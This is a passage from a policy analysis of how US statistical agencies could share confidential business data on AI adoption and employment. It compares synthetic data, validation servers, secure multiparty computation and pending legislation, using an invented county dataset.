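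The Commerce Department issued its order under these conditions. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, suggest that restricted access could partly replace lost public data, but warn that hiring limits and tight budgets may prevent this. They add that some work, such as modelling how tax changes affect households, doesn't suit a secure environment. Staff must also check each new project's results, so admitting more researchers without adding reviewers would lengthen the six-week wait.

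The rules may still change. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau invited comments until 8 September on the security requirements for using confidential data. The agencies are also considering shared services for reviewing applications and checking results, which could help small agencies that can't employ their own specialists.

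### Synthetic data checked against the real records

Synthetic data could let researchers do most of their work without entering a secure site. An agency fits a statistical model to the real records and uses it to generate artificial ones. A researcher writes and tests code on the artificial records, and the agency runs that code on the real ones and returns a checked result, so the researcher never sees a real business's records. A validation server can automate this last step.

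The Census Bureau's Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, released in 2011, contained artificial records for more than 20 million establishments, including their industry, employment, payroll, and opening and closing years. Researchers could ask the bureau to rerun their analysis on the real database. The public version left out each establishment's location and the links between establishments with the same owner, so it could support research on how businesses grow and close nationally, but not a study of one county or one chain.

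A synthetic file reproduces only the relationships that its model includes, so how often its results match the real ones depends on the question. Suppose 20 percent of equally large warehouses use AI, and employment falls by 10 percent at those warehouses and stays the same at the others. If the model leaves out this relationship, the synthetic file will show a fall of about 2 percent in both groups. A researcher using the synthetic file would conclude that AI had no effect, but running the same code on the real records would show the 10-point difference. Synthetic data are therefore safer for preparing an analysis than for drawing conclusions. They are least reliable for new relationships, which the model's designers may not have known to include.

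The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has worked with the IRS on a validation server for tax data. Its prototype adds differentially private noise to each answer and gives researchers two privacy budgets, one for trying out analyses and one for results they want to publish. Before requesting a more accurate answer, researchers can see how much of the budget it would use.

Bowen and three other researchers used real tax records to test the kinds of methods such a server would need. The methods could produce simple statistics about one variable, such as counts and averages, accurately enough to use, but they struggled to produce accurate regression estimates and margins of error. This is a serious weakness for research on AI and jobs. A server might accurately report how many large companies use AI, but estimating whether those companies cut more jobs than others usually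 takes a regression.

An agency could avoid the noise by having staff check each result, as the research data centres do, but it would then need more reviewers. Hart reports that the Census Bureau's ban on publishing synthetic data still allows it to use such data to develop code for a validation server. A synthetic business file may therefore be possible if researchers use it only to prepare code, but a new public file like the one from 2011 probably would not be.

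### Linking records without sharing them

Researchers often need to combine records held by different organisations. For example, one agency may know which companies use AI, and another may know how many people they employ. The simplest way to avoid exchanging names is for both agencies to replace each company's nine-digit employer number with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same number. The agencies can then match their records using the codes.

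A plain hash of an employer number offers little protection, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. Anyone with an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and look up every company. Agencies can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each number before hashing it, but someone then has to guard the key. Hashes also match only when the numbers are identical, so a company that uses different employer numbers for different payrolls could go unmatched. Once the records are linked, whoever holds them can see each company's AI use and headcount together, which may be enough to recognise it.

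With secure multiparty computation, no one needs to hold the linked records. Several computers each receive a random-looking piece of every value and work on the pieces without reassembling the original values. The table shows how three servers could add up employment at the county's three warehouses. Each warehouse splits its headcount into three pieces whose sum, after dropping any thousands, equals the headcount.

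| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated warehouse | 611 | 274 | 435 | 320 |
| Second warehouse | 148 | 507 | 405 | 60 |
| Third warehouse | 902 | 716 | 422 | 40 |
| Sum, without thousands | 661 | 497 | 262 | 420 |

One server's column reveals nothing about any warehouse, and even two servers' columns together would not reveal a headcount. The three sums add up to 1,420, or 420 after dropping the thousands. More elaborate versions can match records and fit statistical models.

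Estonia tested the method on real government records in 2015. Researchers wanted to know whether students who worked during their studies were less likely to graduate on time. To find out, they needed to link tax and education records that the two authorities could not simply hand over. They linked about ten million tax records with half a million education records, keeping the data encrypted throughout the analysis. The same approach could link data on companies' AI use to their payroll records without giving either agency the other's data.

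The method protects the inputs but not the result. The owner of the 60-person warehouse could still use the total of 420 to estimate the automated warehouse's headcount, so an agency would still have to check or protect that total. Analysts also can't look at individual records to find mistakes. If a company reported 3,200 workers at the automated warehouse instead of 320, nobody would notice the error unless the program tested for it. Agencies would have to agree in advance on the data's format, the checks and the analysis, which is easier for a regular statistic than for exploratory research.

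### Access to platforms' data under European law

None of these methods helps if the organisation that holds the records refuses to take part. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers access to data, including data that isn't public.

The researchers apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its European headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it does, it must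 propose an alternative.

This arrangement is stronger than the voluntary agreements in the United States because the company doesn't choose the researchers or the question. Its detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so it is much less tested than the separate duty to let researchers use public posts and similar data. That duty has already led to disputes. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult, and in December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. Companies that resist sharing public posts are likely to contest requests for confidential records more strongly.

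Research on AI and employment would have a weak claim under Article 40. The law covers research into "systemic risks", and the ones it lists include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, but not job losses. It also applies only to companies that run large platforms or search engines, so it wouldn't cover the records of a company that supplies AI scheduling software to warehouses.

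## A sharing scheme for AI deployment data, worked through

The same confidential records can be enough for one user and useless to another. This section uses one invented dataset and several users as an example. The dataset covers 40,000 single-site firms in 500 counties. It records each firm's industry, whether the firm uses AI, what it spent on AI in the past year, and how many people it employed this year and last. One firm in five, or 8,000, uses AI.

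Alder County has 30 manufacturers, of which seven use AI.

| Firm | AI spending | Staff last year | Staff this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7,200,000 | 900 | 810 |
| B | $500,000 | 120 | 120 |
| C | $150,000 | 90 | 90 |
| D to G together | $150,000 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | $8,000,000 | 1,250 | 1,160 |

Three people want to use these records. A county official who plans retraining needs public figures on AI spending and job losses among Alder's manufacturers. An economist wants to estimate how AI affects employment. A journalist wants to check firm A's claims that AI hasn't eliminated any jobs at its plant and that manufacturers that adopt AI are hiring.

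### What each user gets

| Method | County official | Economist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Seven AI users, but no figures for spending or jobs | Comparisons of counties, with places like Alder missing | National rates |
| Coarser categories | Spending of "$5 to $10 million", or figures for five counties together | Comparisons of regions | National rates |
| Noise | Seven users, give or take one or two, and possibly spending and job losses to within about 10 percent | Comparisons of all 500 counties | National rates and a strong hint about firm A |
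| Validation server | Little more than the tables | The gap in job growth between AI users and other firms | National rates |
| Research data centre | Nothing without a research team | The same gap, plus earlier years' staffing records | Nothing |

The agency has to withhold Alder's spending total under the p-percent rule with p at 10, because firm B could use it to work out that firm A spent at most $7.5 million, which is 4 percent above the true figure.

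Both staffing totals pass the same rule, but their difference is riskier. B knows that its own staff didn't change, so the other six firms must have lost 90 people in total. If B assumes that the five smallest firms grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent, A must have cut between 67 and 113 jobs. An agency that tests only each year's total would miss this, so it should also test the change. In Alder, it would then have to withhold at least one of the two years.

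Coarser figures protect A but hide what the official needs to know. In a table of size ranges, 1,250 and 1,160 could both appear as "1,000 to 2,499". If the agency merged Alder with four neighbouring counties, the official might see 40 AI-using manufacturers that spent $21 million and cut their staff from 6,400 to 6,330. Small gains elsewhere would offset some of A's cuts, and the table would not show that all the losses were in Alder.

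Adding noise would give the official the most information. If the agency multiplied each firm's figures by a permanent factor of 1.1 or 0.9, Alder's AI-using manufacturers would appear to have lost either 99 or 81 jobs. Differentially private noise would leave the count of seven usable but obscure the spending total. But the Commerce Department's order bars both kinds of noise from new Census Bureau tables.

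The economist does much better, because 40,000 firms are plenty for a national estimate. Suppose staff numbers fell by an average of 1.5 percent at firms that use AI and rose by 0.5 percent at the others. If individual firms' growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 0.25 points. A validation server could protect this result with almost no loss of accuracy. If it capped recorded growth at 50 percent in either direction, one firm could move the gap by at most about 0.016 points, and the noise added at an ε of 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 points.

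AI may not have caused the gap, however. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that firms may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring for other reasons. If these 8,000 firms were already growing 1.2 points more slowly than the others before they bought AI, only 0.8 points of the gap would be left to explain. The invented dataset has two years of staffing figures, so to check this the economist would have to link it to longer records in a research data centre and wait six months or more.

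The national estimate doesn't help the official much. A 2-point gap applied to 1,250 workers suggests 25 lost jobs, while Alder lost 90.

The journalist can check only half of A's statement. If a national table shows that staff numbers fell at AI-using manufacturers, the claim that such firms are hiring is wrong on average. No method can safely settle the claim about A's own plant, because any table precise enough to disprove it would reveal A's answers. The journalist can ask A to release those answers, since the law binds only the agency. The official could also ask the agency to seek A's permission to publish the county total. A has little reason to agree to either request, so the scheme leaves the people who most need to know about this plant without an answer.

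### Choosing the level of protection

No method satisfies everyone, so an agency has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte treat this as an economic choice in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019). They consider accuracy and privacy public goods, because every reader uses the same table and one privacy-loss budget covers every respondent. Differential privacy provides a curve showing the combinations of accuracy and privacy an agency can achieve. The agency should choose the point where the value of a little more accuracy, summed over everyone, equals the summed value of the privacy lost.

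A simplified version for the invented data shows how the calculation works. Suppose the agency publishes only the number of AI users in each of the 500 counties, with Laplace noise, so that the average error is 1/ε firms. If every firm miscounted sends $3,200 of training money to the wrong place, the errors cost $1.6 million ÷ ε in total. If each of the 40,000 firms would pay v dollars to avoid one unit of ε, the privacy loss costs 40,000 × v × ε. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

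ε = √(1,600,000 ÷ (40,000 × v)) = √(40 ÷ v)

If firms would pay $10 each, the best ε is 2. At $40 it is 1, and at $1,000 it is 0.2.

Nobody knows which of these values is right. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that progress depends on learning more about what people would pay for privacy and accuracy, but few businesses could say what one unit of ε would cost them.

Adding up everyone's preferences also gives little weight to the firm with the most to lose. Suppose A would pay $500,000 to protect its figures and the other 39,999 firms would pay $10 each. The best ε falls only from 2 to about 1.3, because the calculation pools A's stake with everyone else's. Title 13 instead makes its promise to each establishment, and an agency can't break that promise on the grounds that the public would gain more than the establishment would lose. But the law still leaves agencies to decide how much disclosure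 is too much. Abowd and Schmutte's method is therefore more defensible for choosing among levels of protection that the law already permits than for deciding what the law should permit.

Their curve also covers only published statistics. An agency can serve the economist well through a research data centre without loosening protections on the public tables, so it should first decide which questions need a public answer. Alder's official needs one, but for the economist only the final estimate has to be public.

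Businesses would tend to ask for too much protection and users for too little, because neither side bears the harm its choice would do to the other. In 2026 the Commerce Department chose the level of protection itself. It would be better for the head of the statistical agency to publish several options, each with the typical error for a county like Alder and the risk to a firm like A, and to choose one after hearing from both sides.

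This arrangement needs an agency head who can make an unpopular decision without being fired. In summer 2025 the President fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Census Project's *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in response, that would restrict the President's power to fire the heads of that bureau, the Census Bureau and other statistical agencies.

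### Why regulators must collect their own records

Suppose a safety inspector suspects that A's AI-controlled presses have injured workers. The dataset shows that A uses AI and how much A spends on it, but CIPSEA doesn't let the statistical agency give the inspector this information. A answered on the understanding that the law limits the agency to statistical uses, which exclude regulation, law enforcement and anything else that affects the rights or benefits of a particular respondent.

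Regulators have tried to get around promises of confidentiality before. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the St. Regis Paper Company, could demand the company's own copies of its census reports. Congress amended Title 13 the following year to protect those copies.

If inspectors could read the answers, A's safest response would be to deny using AI or not to reply. If a quarter of the 8,000 AI users denied using it, the recorded rate of AI use would fall from 20 to 15 percent. The firms that hid their use would probably be those with the most controversial systems, so the economist's estimate would be biased too.

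Statistical records are also poor evidence against a company. Agencies fill in missing answers with estimates, so a company could be fined over a number it never supplied. Even when a company does answer, the employee who completes the form may not know about every AI system in the plant.

A regulator that needs to know which plants run which systems should therefore require firms to register the systems, report incidents or admit inspectors, under powers the law gives it for that purpose. The firm then knows who will read its answers and can contest the regulator's conclusions. A statistical agency could safely add a regulator's register to its own data, as the Census Bureau does with tax records, as long as it never sends identifiable records back.

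One Senate bill combines the two kinds of collection. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The survey answers should stay confidential, while a layoff notice identifies the employer, so the two need separate forms and legal powers. The notice could answer the journalist's question, but probably not about A, which cut 90 of its 900 staff. Federal law generally defines a mass layoff as one that affects at least 50 people and a third of a site's staff, or at least 500 people.

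### Linking AI surveys to employment records

The proposal closest to the invented dataset is in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group. Goldschlag recommends linking firms' answers in BTOS and the Annual Business Survey to the LEHD records. The Census Bureau could then compare employment, hiring and departures at firms that use AI and firms that don't, by industry and place.

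Low response rates would limit what the economist and the official could learn. If only one in ten firms in the invented dataset had answered the AI questions, as in BTOS, the economist would have 4,000 firms. The standard error of the gap would rise from 0.25 to about 0.8 points, and the economist could still detect a 2-point gap. But there would be a 90 percent chance that A was missing, in which case a table for Alder would show no job losses.

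Goldschlag also suggests that AI companies share information about their business customers, which the agencies could match to their own records under the usual confidentiality rules. The Census Bureau already matches patents to businesses in this way. The match would include A if A bought AI directly from a participating company, whether or not A answered a survey. It would miss AI that came inside other software. Rivals could also be nearly certain that A was in the data.

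Linked tables would need more cells, and many cells in the existing tables are blank. Goldschlag reports that about 28 percent of state-level BTOS observations are missing and attributes this to confidentiality, although the bureau marks imprecise estimates with the same symbol. The plan therefore offers more to economists than to county officials, and it also recommends extra research data centre funding for economists.

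Adding occupations to the employment records would help the official more, by showing whether the 90 people who left A were machinists or clerks. Most states don't ask employers for occupations in their quarterly wage reports, though Washington has begun to. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather add occupations to these reports than to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey that only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete. Federal agencies have limited authority over the states' forms, so the foundation suggests federal legislation, funding or voluntary standards.

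The linking plan remains a recommendation, but it has some political support. In March, nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the agencies asking them to link data across agencies. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also called for linking business surveys to data on hiring and wages.

### Sharing between the three economic statistics agencies

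In 2002, CIPSEA authorised the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to share business data. According to the American Economic Association's *AEA Statement on Data Synchronization*, Congress has never changed tax law to let them do so fully. The association's *Data Synchronization* (2023) explains that the Census Bureau can use tax information on many types of business, the Bureau of Economic Analysis only on corporations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics on none.

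These limits also block data that didn't come from tax returns. The Census Bureau's master list of businesses mixes tax records with survey answers so thoroughly that the Bureau can't separate them, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Proposal for Data Sync* (2021). If the Census Bureau recorded 810 workers at firm A and the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 890, neither could easily find out why the counts differed. An economist comparing A's jobs before and after it adopted AI might get a different answer from each agency's data.

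A House bill introduced on 20 December 2024 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 10546*, 2024) would have given the two other agencies access to business tax data for statistical purposes, but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In October 2026 the Census Bureau announced a narrower plan to share business data with the Bureau of Economic Analysis (The Census Project, *FRN on Census Bureau Data Sharing with BEA*, 2026). The plan doesn't include the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has the monthly job counts.

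The administration has also proposed merging all three agencies within the Commerce Department. The Census Project's *Department of Commerce Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Census Budget Details* (2025) notes that the budget request gave no timetable or process. A merger alone wouldn't change the tax code, and it could lead the department to extend its ban on noise to labour statistics. More sharing between agencies would make the figures more consistent, but it wouldn't give the official or the journalist any access.

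### The AI DATA Act and the AWARE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require the Census Bureau to include questions in BTOS about AI's effects on hiring, departures, vacancies and occupations. The bureau would publish the results every quarter for ten years. It already publishes figures on AI use every two weeks but has asked its fuller set of questions about jobs only twice, so the main gain would be a regular series on jobs.

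The bill also calls for an annual report in which the Labor and Commerce departments "overlay" industry-level survey results on labour statistics. The sponsor's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), describes this as using integrated data. But an overlay doesn't connect a firm's AI use to its own staffing. With 19 sectors, the economist would have 19 points to compare instead of 40,000 firms, and couldn't tell whether the manufacturers that cut jobs were the ones using AI.

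The bill doesn't cover confidentiality or researchers' access, and it doesn't provide for BTOS results by place. It would give the economist a useful public series but Alder's official almost nothing. Senator Mark Kelly and two Republican colleagues introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, and it is apparently still in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would instead give the job to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. As introduced on 22 June 2026, it would require the bureau to start collecting statistics on AI use within 18 months of enactment. The Office of Representative Tim Walberg's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026) argues that no consistent or timely method exists for measuring how employers use AI.

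Scott (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, disagrees in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott (VA-03)*. He says that other agencies already do most of this work and that the bill would divert an underfunded bureau from its employment and price data without providing new money. The concern about resources is serious. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that staffing cuts have hit both bureaus hard and that experts expect it will take time to replace the lost expertise.

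The charge of duplication is weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already has monthly employment for nearly every workplace, so it could compare A's answers about AI with A's job counts without using tax data. The Commerce Department's order doesn't bind the bureau, so it could also publish noisy figures for Alder. The bill requires neither step. Scott would be right about duplication if the bureau only produced another national rate of AI use.

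The committee approved an amended version 19 to 14 in late June, according to a vote record from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. In August, the bill-tracking website Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest step.

### Asking workers, and opening the records

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also plans to ask people about AI in the American Time Use Survey, in which respondents report everything they did over 24 hours. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions are expected to run for two years from January 2027. They cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, and how their use relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. In July 2026 the bureau opened a two-month comment period and was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

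The time-use survey could show whether people who use AI spend fewer hours on paperwork, which the 40,000 firms' records can't. It is also the only plan here with a firm intention to publish individual records for anyone to download, so even the journalist could use them. But because it surveys people rather than firms, it can't show what A spends on AI or why 90 people left. A national sample is also unlikely to include enough people from Alder for the official to learn anything about the county.

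Of the bills, the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* goes furthest on access. It includes a provision on cost-effective reforms to give researchers secure access to individual records from the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies. Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025, and it had a subcommittee hearing in July 2026 but apparently no vote. Faster access to linked records would help the economist more than another published table. The safeguards the provision mentions come from the Privacy Act of 1974, which protects individuals but not companies, so firm A would still depend on Title 13 and CIPSEA for protection.
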